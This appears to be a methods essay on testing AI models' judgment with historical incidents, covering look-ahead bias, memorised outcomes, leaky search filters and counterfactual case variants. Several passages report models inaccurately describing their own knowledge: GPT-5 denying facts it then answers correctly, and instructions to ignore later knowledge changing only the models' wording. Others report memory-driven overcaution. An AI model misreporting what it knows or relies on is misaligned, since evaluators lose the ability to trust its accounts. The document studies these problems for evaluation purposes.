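The evaluator should treat a case as having no single right answer if the best option changes within the range of probabilities and losses that informed people would accept, or if a panel that hasn't seen the ending remains divided after discussing its reasons. This should be settled before any model is run, because it is easy to call a question ambiguous after a favourite model gets it wrong. Such a case can still have wrong answers. Kennedy's advisers could reasonably disagree about whether to choose a blockade or an air strike, but a model that recommended a nuclear attack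 on Moscow on the first day should fail under any answer key.

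## The model's memory of how the event ended

Even a fair answer key is of little use if the model already knows how the incident ended, because the model can pick the right option without weighing any evidence. Finance researchers call this problem *look-ahead bias* and have studied it closely because they often test models' predictions on past markets. Yet *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8 percent acknowledged it.

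### What a model can remember

A model may remember the wording of the report, the outcome of the incident, or what was going on in the world at the time.

A model that has memorised parts of the NTSB's report on Flight 1549 can repeat the findings in the investigators' own words, which will score well on any rubric based on that report. But memorisation can also cause errors. The model might tell the crew to use a checklist for low-altitude engine failure that the NTSB recommended only after the accident.

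A model can remember how an incident ended even if it can't quote the report. For example, it can know that everyone survived the landing on the Hudson. It can then use that memory to answer, choosing what the people involved did if the incident ended well and something else if it ended badly.

A model that doesn't recognise the Petrov case might still know from its general knowledge of the period that nobody launched a nuclear attack in the 1980s. Some knowledge of the period is legitimate, since Petrov also knew about the airliner and the new satellites. The evaluator only needs to exclude what people learned later, but a model's training mixes that with what they knew at the time.

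Memory of how an event ended can make a model overcautious. The space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 12 January 1986, sixteen days before the *Challenger* disaster, and landed safely. A model that reads about a shuttle launch in January 1986 may advise against it because it associates the date with *Challenger*. If a test includes only disasters, this overcaution will look like good judgment.

### HindsightBench: changing only the date

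*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured how much a date alone changes a model's predictions. It used 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only figures that were public at the time. The model reads one snapshot and writes eight short hypotheses about what will happen next, each with a direction, such as *bearish* (the market will fall).

Jia prepared four versions of the snapshots:

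- **Revealed:** the model sees the date and the accompanying context.
- **Date only:** it sees the date, but Jia removes other details that would identify the month.
- **Masked:** it sees neither the date nor those details.
- **False date:** it sees the real figures with a date that is five and a half years off.

For each version, Jia subtracted the share of bearish hypotheses in 36 calm months from the share in 11 crisis months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis. Some gap is reasonable, because the figures were worse in 2008. But if the model is reasoning from the figures, adding the date to a masked snapshot shouldn't widen the gap.

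The date widened the gap in all six 2026 models that Jia tested, in four of the five 2025 models, and in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the gap grew by 19.3 percentage points.

The false dates show how this memory produces overcaution. Jia sorted the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, once by the false date and once by the true one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between the two groups was 49.5 points wider when sorted by the false date. The model predicted falling markets for months labeled with a crisis date, even though the figures came from another year.

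Two further probes measured what the models knew. In one, the model had to date a masked snapshot. In the other, it got only a date and had to recall which way the market went, 20 times for each month. The results did not consistently match how much seeing a date affected a model's predictions. Qwen3.6-27B identified the year of only 9 percent of the masked snapshots, yet its predictions changed strongly when it saw a date. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, offered recollections of the market up to its training cutoff, but seeing the date had no measurable effect on its predictions. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a recall test alone that memory is changing a model's decisions.

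The recall probe also gives an *effective cutoff*, the last month for which a model recalls results more than occasionally. Seven of the models had both a measurable effective cutoff and an official cutoff date. The effective cutoff was up to eight months earlier than the official date in five of them, matched it in one, and was a month later in one.

These results can depend on how someone runs the model. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Evaluators should therefore check for memory on the exact version of the model they plan to evaluate.

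### Asking the model what it recalls

Jia adapted the recall probe from Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news or figures, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability it gave each word and defined its *lookahead propensity* as

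LAP = P(up) + P(down).

Kodak shows how strong this recall can be. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Given only the company and the date of the jump, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. A test that gave the model the loan headline and asked for a forecast would mostly measure whether it remembered the jump. Across all the companies, average LAP was clearly above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the cutoff.

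A model can remember a result without using it, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether recall was feeding the forecasts. They had the model forecast share prices from headlines and fitted

return = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × LAP + *d* × (forecast × LAP).

A positive *d* means the forecasts work better on days the model seems to remember. *d* was positive, and when LAP rose by one standard deviation, the forecast's effect grew by about 32 percent of its usual size. The pattern disappeared for 2024, which the model had not seen in training.

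LAP measures whether a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. Jia found three small models that kept naming a direction but were right no more than half the time. They were guessing, so their apparent recall never declined for later dates.

Models also deny knowing things they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated financial facts, such as month-end share prices. They excluded facts that a model could get by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76 percent of the rest, where guessing would have scored about 27 percent, but it claimed to know only 38 percent of the facts. Of those it said it didn't know, it still got 61 percent right. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly "guessed" 55.51.

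Asking a model whether it recognises an incident is therefore not enough. The evaluator should also make the model choose among several plausible endings, with no "unknown" option, and check whether it picks the real one more often than chance would.

### From economic data to incidents

Jia's design would be easy to adapt to *Challenger*. An evaluator could give the model the record of O-ring damage and the forecast temperature with the shuttle's name and the date, with only the date, and with neither. For the false-date version, the evaluator could describe *Columbia*'s launch but give it *Challenger*'s date, 28 January. A model that advises delay more often under that date is reacting to the date itself.

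We don't know how large the effect would be. Jia's smaller check on Treasury yields found a date effect of 21 to 63 points in the three models tested, but Treasury yields are still economic data. Neither Jia nor Gao and colleagues tested accidents, medical errors or political crises. The cue that triggers the memory may also be different. September 2008 is widely associated with the financial crisis, but a model may not connect 15 January 2009 with the Hudson River plane landing until the scenario mentions the birds and the river.

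Incidents are also harder to use in a regression than share prices. Economists have thousands of daily prices, all with the same two possible directions, but an evaluator may have 100 incidents with little in common. A simpler calculation can still help. Suppose a model answers 76 of 100 cases correctly, and a forced-choice test suggests that it remembers how 40 of them ended. If it got all 40 right, it answered 36 of the other 60 correctly, or 60 percent. That is probably a better estimate than 76 percent of how well it judges unfamiliar cases. It is still rough, because famous incidents may be easier or harder than obscure ones even for a model that remembers neither.

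### Telling the model to forget

The simplest defence is an instruction such as "use only what people knew before 26 September 1983". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions were settled before every model's training cutoff and the rest after it. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

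Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of the gap between the two sets.

Two comparisons make it unlikely that the newer questions were simply harder. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions settled after both cutoffs.

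Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues had the models reason in writing and checked for references to anything after the cutoff. Models trained specifically to reason made no such references in 98.8 percent of their answers, yet their gap between old and new questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. A model can argue from base rates and still arrive at the ending it remembers, so if its reasoning on the Petrov case never mentions 1983, that is very little evidence that it didn't rely on memory.

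The instruction worked worst on geopolitical questions, where it closed only 33 percent of the gap, compared with 91 percent for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes an event harder to suppress. Their published human comparison pools all the topics, so some of this difference could come from how hard the questions were. Still, the instruction may work poorly on an event as heavily covered as the Cuban Missile Crisis. It might work better on an obscure hospital error, but that should be tested before anyone relies on it.

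Qian and colleagues found much the same when they told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a past date. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the result fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent, so the instruction mostly changed how the model described its answers.

Models may use later knowledge because they can't tell what came before a given date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to put events in order after checking that they knew the year of each one. GPT-4.1 ordered five twentieth-century events correctly in 45 percent of trials and never ordered 20 correctly. But GPT-5, with a medium or high reasoning setting, made no mistakes on lists of any length tested. Confusion about dates may therefore explain some failures in older models, but not why a model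 that can sort events perfectly still uses later knowledge.

### Keeping the ending off the page

If a model can't ignore a fact, the evaluator can withhold it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches in decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 the same 65 scenarios with and without the person's race and gender.

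Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know these details made things worse. The average difference between GPT-4.1's answers and those it gave without the details rose from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Christian and Mazor then let each model consult a fresh copy of itself that had received the scenario without the details, a method they call *self-blinding*. Both models mostly accepted the copy's decision, and the measurable bias for or against particular groups disappeared.

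Self-blinding is useful when the ending is in the prompt. A model that has read the whole accident report can send a fresh copy a shortened version that omits the ending and ask what the copy would do. But the copy has the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. If those weights store the fact that the Soviet alarm was false, deleting it from the prompt doesn't remove it from the copy. The same limitation applies to graders that remember the ending.

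The model's memory is also a problem when the case is a set of files. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents look for the causes of past software failures in heavy vehicles. For each failure, the agents get the code as it stood just before the fix, with a limited stretch of earlier history. They can't open the fix, the diagnosis or anything else that came later. This is about as thorough as withholding can be, but it protects the test only if the model didn't see the fix in training.

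Developers might one day use *machine unlearning* to remove particular memories from a model's weights. Li and colleagues tested only prompts and leave open whether unlearning would work better.

### Disguising the incident

Disguising a case leaves the model's memory of the event in place but is meant to keep the model from connecting the two. The evidence from finance on whether this works is mixed. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite earlier work in which hiding company names in news headlines removed look-ahead bias, but also two studies in which models could still identify the companies in long anonymised documents. Besides the name, a long document contains many more small clues than a headline does, and together these can identify a company.

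Incident cases are closer to the long documents. An evaluator can rename Flight 1549, move it to another country and change the year, but a jet that loses both engines to birds just after take-off, with a river below and a runway behind, is still easy to recognise. Those facts also make the decision hard, so removing them to hide the incident would turn the case into a different problem. Carter Racing is hard to recognise as *Challenger* partly because it changes what was at stake. An evaluator who changes the decisive facts is writing a counterfactual variant rather than disguising the incident.

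Removing only an obvious clue, such as the date, can also fail. In Jia's test, the date and the surrounding context together widened GPT-5.4-mini's gap by 33.8 points, 19.4 of which came from the context. Deleting only the date could therefore have left more than half of the effect. But for most of the other models, the context added little once the date was there.

To check a disguise, the evaluator can give the finished case to the model in a separate conversation and ask which real event it resembles. A correct answer means the disguise has failed. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it worked, given how often GPT-5 denied knowing things. It is safer to also compare the model's decisions on the disguised and undisguised versions. If the decisions differ, the model may have used its memory in the undisguised version, although a change of setting can also affect its answers. If the decisions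 are the same, the model may have recognised the event in both versions.

### Choosing incidents after the cutoff

A model can't remember an event that happened after its training data ends. Using only such events is the cleanest defence available for an ordinary model, and Li and colleagues recommend it. When an evaluator compares several models, the incidents have to be newer than the latest training cutoff among them.

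The stated cutoff is only a guide to where a model's memory ends. Kong and colleagues cite cases in which models gave specific information about events after their stated cutoffs, and developers can add newer material in later training. More often, the measured boundary falls before the stated date, so relying on the stated date is safe but excludes usable cases. The boundary also depends on how researchers measure it. For Llama-3.3-70B, Qian and colleagues found that accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before the stated cutoff of December 2023. Gao and colleagues found that the same model still named share-price directions until that cutoff, so it evidently kept answering after it could no longer answer correctly. An evaluator should leave a margin of several months after the later of the stated and measured dates.

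Whether a model could remember an accident's outcome depends on when the public learned it. HypoArena's 2025 limit for accident cases applies to the reports' release dates, but the accidents happened earlier, often by a year or more. A model could have learned from the news how an accident ended long before the official report appeared. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models in the benchmark, could also have trained on reports from the first eight months of 2025, because its stated cutoff is August 2025.

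Waiting for newer reports soon becomes impractical. Jia's measured cutoff for GPT-5.4-mini is September 2025, so an accident the model has no memory of would have to date from October 2025 or later. If investigators take 15 months, the first suitable report will appear in January 2027, when the evaluator will probably want to test a newer model. Evaluators could instead use preliminary reports, which the NTSB usually publishes within about a month of a serious accident. These contain facts but no probable cause, which also reduces the hindsight in the text. However, they have far less detail about what the crew knew.

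### HypoArena's undated post-mortems

HypoArena also has 146 cases from post-mortems of computer outages, with no date limit. According to *Before the Action*, each post-mortem describes a specific system and chain of failures that is "unlikely to appear verbatim" in training data, so contamination is less of a risk than with published papers.

This is a weak argument. The post-mortems come from companies' engineering blogs and widely used public lists of outages, the sort of pages that developers collect for training. Even if no model can recite them, a model may remember what went wrong. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted the wrong database directory, and people have retold the story in talks and articles ever since. A model doesn't need to remember the original wording to suggest human error when it reads about a database that suddenly disappeared.

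Remembering the outcome may do only limited damage to the results, because HypoArena doesn't grade a hypothesis on whether it is true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the two highest-rated models on both the outages and the accident cases, which, unlike the outages, have a date limit. This suggests that memory didn't decide which models ranked highest. But if all the models remember the same famous outages, their ranking could stay the same while their answers look more insightful than they would on a new outage. The builders could check this by comparing answers on old and recent post-mortems, and by asking each model for the cause given only the company's name and the date.

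### When the model can search the web

Choosing a recent incident doesn't help if the model can look up how it ended. Evaluators often let a model search but restrict the results to pages from before the decision point. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions that had already been settled.

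| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which at least one page gave major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions for which at least one page gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

A language model rated the pages. It agreed exactly with human raters on 76 percent of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

The date filters fail in several ways. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but a box of related stories on the page included one about a launch in December 2023. Some pages carry the wrong date. A page can also reveal the answer by leaving an event out. For example, a timeline of US-Iran relations that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none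 by 2024.

On 93 questions from 2025, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, almost the same as with no pages. With pages that contained major later information, its score improved to 0.108, and someone who saw only that figure would think the model was a good forecaster.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the outcome. They didn't test this, and they note that it may not be perfect if a current search engine ranks the saved pages. For example, a page about an obscure valve is more likely to come first once the valve has caused an explosion. For most incident cases, the evaluator can avoid the problem by turning off web access, which Petrov didn't have either, and supplying a fixed set of documents.

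### Records that nobody has published

Hospitals, airlines and software companies have many incident records they have never released. A model can't have memorised an internal review that was never online, even if the incident happened years before its training cutoff.

The evaluator should still check whether the incident itself reached the press. A patient's death may appear in a local newspaper or a court judgment even if the hospital's review is secret. Secrecy also means that outsiders can't inspect the cases or repeat the test. Legal restrictions may also stop the organisation from sending its records to another company's model.

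Unpublished cases are only sure to stay out of training data while they remain private. HypoArena's cases and reference answers are already public. One compromise is to publish the method and a few sample cases, and keep the remaining cases on a server where approved researchers can submit models for testing.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

Some researchers avoid the problem by training a model from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on books, parliamentary debates and other English texts dated 1700 to 1913. In principle, it would be an ideal subject for a case about the July 1914 crisis, because its training texts predate the world war that followed.

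Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, which the researchers had to filter out. Teaching the model to follow instructions can also let in later knowledge, since developers usually do this with examples from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues built the answers in their examples from words in the old source texts, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Another team had less success with Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and is one of the largest models of its kind, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Talkie's training text is supposed to stop at the end of 1930, yet the model correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

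The bigger drawback is that these models aren't very capable. TypewriterLM answered 43 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters. Some of that gap exists because TypewriterLM has never read about modern science, but a model at this level is unlikely to handle a long case about mobilisation plans and alliances.

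Models with more recent cutoffs are also available. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a Polish model trained on pre-1918 text, lists several families of them, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. An evaluator could give the 2008 version the case of Flight 1549 and be fairly sure that its training data did not include the landing on the Hudson. But when Qian and colleagues tested five ChronoGPT versions on financial facts, all of them scored close to chance, even on facts from before their cutoffs. Related models of similar size often picked the first option regardless of the question.

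Most evaluators need to know how a particular current model decides, and testing even a capable date-limited model would not show them that. A good result from a model trained only on text up to 2008 would show that the case can be solved without knowing the ending, but not whether the current model a hospital is considering solved it that way.

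## Counterfactual variants of real cases

If an evaluator can't remove a model's memory of an event, they can change the case so that relying on the memory leads to the wrong answer. A *counterfactual variant* is a copy of a case with one or more facts deliberately changed. Suppose the forecast for the *Challenger* launch is 75°F instead of about 31°F. Waiting for a warmer day would then gain nothing, so the O-rings would no longer be a reason to delay. A model that has weighed the flight history should drop its objection, while one that only remembers the disaster will probably still advise against launching.

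Language researchers developed the method because reading tests contain patterns that let a model guess. In DROP, a reading test about numbers, the most common answer to "how many" questions is 2. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that test builders make small edits to some items, usually so that the right answer changes. An item's edited copies form its *contrast set*, and a model passes only if it gets the original and every copy right.

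The researchers did this for ten tests. On DROP, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it passed only 39 percent of the sets. The researchers also took four of the tests themselves, using questions that others had edited. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on these than on the originals, so the edits did not make the questions much harder for careful readers.

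### What changes and what should follow

Variants differ in what the evaluator changes and in how a good answer should respond.

| Edit | Example from *Challenger* | What should follow | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The shuttle has another name | The decision stays the same | Reacting to names, dates or wording |
| Decisive | The forecast is 75°F | The decision flips | Repeating a remembered ending, or always giving the same answer |
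| Graded | The forecast rises from 31°F to 75°F in steps | The estimated risk falls with each step | Treating every warning as equally serious |

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses irrelevant edits. It adds one phrase to a description of an emergency patient, for example that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. HindsightBench's false dates are also irrelevant edits, since a date shouldn't change what a set of economic figures means. But a model can pass this kind of test without any judgment, because the right answer never changes. A model that has memorized the outcome, or one that always stops, will give the same answer to every version.

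Decisive edits expose both of those models, but they don't remove hindsight from the text. If the *Challenger* case gives little besides the temperature of every flight, because the inquiry found that temperature mattered, the variant does the same, and a model can tell from either version that temperature is important. A decisive edit also can't correct a bad answer key, because the evaluator works out the new answer from the same reasoning as the old one.

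Graded edits test whether a model's confidence follows the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the ideal response:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real / chance of it if not).

Suppose an officer in Petrov's position thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an attack is real, and then radar picks up a contact that is four times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. The probability should rise to 80 percent. If the contact is 20 times as likely in a real attack, it should rise to 95 percent. If the satellite system merely repeats its last message, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

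Across 4,545 comparisons in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), adding neutral information to a patient's record left the models' predicted risk unchanged. Adding redundant information moved it by only 0.74 percentage points on average, and not at all in 97 percent of comparisons. New evidence about the patient's breathing had a much larger effect. When the evidence was subtle, the models responded slightly more to improvement than to deterioration. As it got stronger, they responded more and more to deterioration. A test with a single decisive edit would miss this, because a model can change its answer in the right direction and still change its estimate by the wrong amount.

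For written answers, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark of 5 to a model that changes its diagnosis and confidence in proportion to the new evidence, without counting related findings twice. A model that moves in the right direction but ignores the strength of the evidence gets 3. However, graded edits don't show at what level of risk a model should change its decision, because that level depends on the losses.

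### Scoring originals and twins together

A *twin* here means a variant in which the right action is reversed. Suppose an evaluator has 50 original cases and a twin for each. One model gives the answer it remembers from history to both the original and its twin. Another model remembers none of the cases and is right 80 percent of the time, independently on each case.

| Model | Originals | Twins | All 100 cases | Both right in a pair |
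|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats history's lesson | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Remembers 20 incidents, right 80% of the time on the rest | 88% | 48% | 68% | 38% |

A model that repeats what happened in the real case would rank first on the originals alone, but it scores below a coin flip on pairs. The 64 percent pair score is 0.8 × 0.8, which assumes that mistakes on an original and its twin are independent. In practice, mistakes often cluster, because a case about unfamiliar equipment, for example, is hard in both versions. A model that gets 80 percent on each half could score anywhere from 60 to 80 percent on pairs. With only 50 pairs, a true rate of 64 percent also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

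The last row is probably closest to a real model. If *m* is the share of incidents that a model answers from memory and *q* is its accuracy on the others, the model scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*q* on the originals and (1 − *m*)*q* on the twins. The difference is *m*, here 88 − 48 = 40 percent, or 20 incidents out of 50. This assumes that the remembered answer is always right for the original and that the twins are no harder in other ways.

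If all 50 originals are accidents in which stopping was right, a model that always stops and a model that repeats history both score 100, 0 and 0. The evaluator can tell them apart by including originals in which carrying on was right, such as matched non-events. In those pairs, the model that repeats history still gets the original right and the twin wrong, while the model that always stops does the reverse.

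Pair scores are easy to overinterpret. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a medical team wrote 217 pairs of patients' stories about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness, each pair differing by the smallest edit that changes the diagnosis. Across the eight setups tested, accuracy on the originals was 17 to 31 points higher than accuracy on pairs. The researchers present this gap as hidden fragility, but the model in the table that is right 80 percent of the time has a gap of 16 points even though it doesn't stick to one answer when the story changes.

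GPT-4o, a 2024 model tested with a system for looking up medical references, got 167 originals (77.0 percent), 139 twins (64.1 percent) and 107 pairs (49.3 percent) right. If its mistakes on the two halves were unrelated, its expected pair score would be 0.770 × 0.641 = 49.3 percent, the same as its actual score. Even if it had done as well on the twins as on the originals, its pair score would have been about 18 points below its score on the originals. The drop from 167 to 139 is therefore better evidence of a weakness than the pair score.

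Recording which wrong answer a model gave also helps. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedEinst* for 5,383 pairs built from a dataset of artificial patients. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 percent of the originals correctly, but got both cases right in only 15.8 percent of pairs. When it got the original right but the twin wrong, it usually repeated the original diagnosis (28.2 percent of all pairs) rather than giving some other wrong answer (10.3 percent). Repeated diagnoses therefore made up about three quarters of these failures. The pairs were chosen to be hard, since the two diagnoses had to be almost equally likely at first, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

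Current models often do change their decisions. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) edited one earlier message in each of 60 conversations about everyday tasks so that a hazard was either present or absent. Everything else, including the final request, stayed the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The model should intervene when the hazard is present and go ahead when it is absent. Each model answered every version three times. The pair scores below are calculated from the study's counts.

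| Model | Intervened when the hazard was present | Went ahead when it was gone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 71% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 87% | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 80% | 85% | 66% |

Claude Opus 5.5 would look clearly better than Kimi-K3 if only the hazardous versions were counted. The two are practically equal when each hazardous version is paired with its safe one, because Opus 5.5 held back more often when the danger was gone. Sixty conversations are too few to rank models this close, and Opus 5.5 also did the grading. The scenarios are invented from documented hazards, so they don't test memory of a real event.

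### Altered cancer trials

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) comes closer to testing memory because it uses real records that the models may have read. It covers 250 cancer trials published in seven leading journals between 2005 and 2023. The models had to decide whether each trial had achieved its main goal, and 58.4 percent of the trials had.

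The researchers created the variants by reversing the reported result and changing as little else as possible. They then added the original DOI, a code that identifies a published paper, to see whether it would make the model revert to the real result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for the altered trials means answers that match the altered text.

| What the model read | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
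|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Altered title and abstract | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Altered title and abstract, original DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The models almost always followed the altered text. Adding the DOI lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about a point each, which could be chance. This is reassuring for people who use models to summarise research, but less so for a test of judgment. An abstract usually states whether the trial succeeded, so the model only has to read it. A decision case stops before the outcome, so the model has to work out an answer from conflicting evidence, and memory can influence that answer more easily.

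The models were right 79 to 88 percent of the time from the title alone, although few titles can have stated the result outright, since only 13 of the 250 needed editing when the result was reversed. The models must have used subtler hints, memory of the trial, or both. The DOI scores are a little above the 58.4 percent that a model would get by always answering "positive". They are harder to interpret because a DOI can also reveal the journal and the year, and some journals may publish more successful trials than others.

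GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the altered abstracts than on the real ones, possibly because someone who reverses a result tends to write the new one more plainly than the original authors did. If so, the altered abstracts were easier to read, and the comparison understates any effect of memory.

### When the original is too familiar

Models do much worse when the original is famous and the change is a small detail. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because it is the next day. Nine models averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. A hundred people, most of whom didn't know the riddles,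 scored 50.5 percent on the real ones and 80.5 percent on the altered ones.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is fairly direct evidence that memorization caused some of the errors. However, none of the models had a reasoning mode switched on. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Prompts for structured thinking narrowed the gap between scores on the original and altered puzzles but didn't close it.

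The problem occurs in medical ethics as well as in puzzles. Researchers from Mount Sinai and Rabin Medical Center altered well-known ethics scenarios. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that AI models sometimes missed the change and usually gave the familiar answer.

Windisch's models followed the changed text of cancer trials, while Fascendini's often didn't follow the changed text of riddles, probably because a trial is less familiar and its result is harder to overlook. If so, models are more likely to overlook a change to the Petrov case than a change to a hospital error that only a regional journal reported, because the Petrov story is famous and the decisive change might be one line from the radar operators.

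### Changing how a real dilemma is told

Irrelevant edits can have surprisingly large effects. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged the dilemmas, blaming the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or declining to decide. The researchers then varied how each story was told and counted how often the verdict changed.

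Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. Adding a line meant to sway the reader, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", changed 10.8 percent. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3 percent. The third-person versions changed the most verdicts, 27.3 percent.

Some of these changes would have happened without the edits, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. When the researchers ran the original dilemmas three times, the models' answers were inconsistent on 8.3 percent of them. The researchers conclude that the effect of the small edits is mostly within this noise, but their comparison understates the effect. The 8.3 percent counts every dilemma in which any of three answers differed, while the 7.5 percent for small edits compares a single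 new answer with the majority of three. If a model departs from its usual answer 2 percent of the time, its answers will be inconsistent across three runs about 6 percent of the time. The small edits therefore probably had some effect of their own.

Changing the instructions affected verdicts about as much as changing the point of view. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8 percent of verdicts on the unedited stories changed. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5 percent. If an evaluator presents the original Petrov case to a model as "you are the duty officer", but presents the counterfactual variant as a story about an officer in another country, they could easily mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the evidence.

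The study measures consistency, not correctness, since nobody established who was in the wrong. Whether the lines meant to sway the reader are irrelevant is also a matter of opinion. If most of a narrator's friends think he overreacted, that is weak evidence that he did, and a model that takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake. Verdicts that blamed both people or neither changed about half the time, compared with 9 percent of those that blamed only the other person. When a case has no clear answer, a changed verdict may mean only that the case was close.

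### Where edited cases go wrong

A variant never happened, so there is no record of its outcome. Outcomes are a poor guide to which decision was right, but they often lead to investigations, which can show how risky each option was. Suppose a variant of Flight 1549 puts the aircraft 1,500 feet higher when the controller offers runway 13. Turning back now looks better, but the NTSB's simulator trials didn't cover that situation. The evaluator needs new trials, or pilots who can judge how far the aircraft would glide, and errors in the pilots' judgment would make the answer less reliable.

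Changing one fact can also make others implausible. If the evaluator changes the *Challenger* forecast to 75°F, the engineers no longer have a reason to call for a delay because of the cold, but the case still describes them doing so. A careful model may notice the contradiction and hold back from recommending a launch, which will look like a failure to update its answer. The evaluator can remove the contradiction by deleting the dispute between engineers and managers, but that dispute made the decision hard.

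The evaluator could instead keep the cold morning and change the flight history, so that the O-rings were damaged as often on warm days as on cold ones and sealed well in the bench test at 50°F. The dispute then makes sense, but the right answer is less certain, because the forecast is still more than 20 degrees colder than at any earlier launch and a sensible person might delay for that reason alone. With real incidents, the evaluator often has to choose between a small edit, a believable story and a clear answer.

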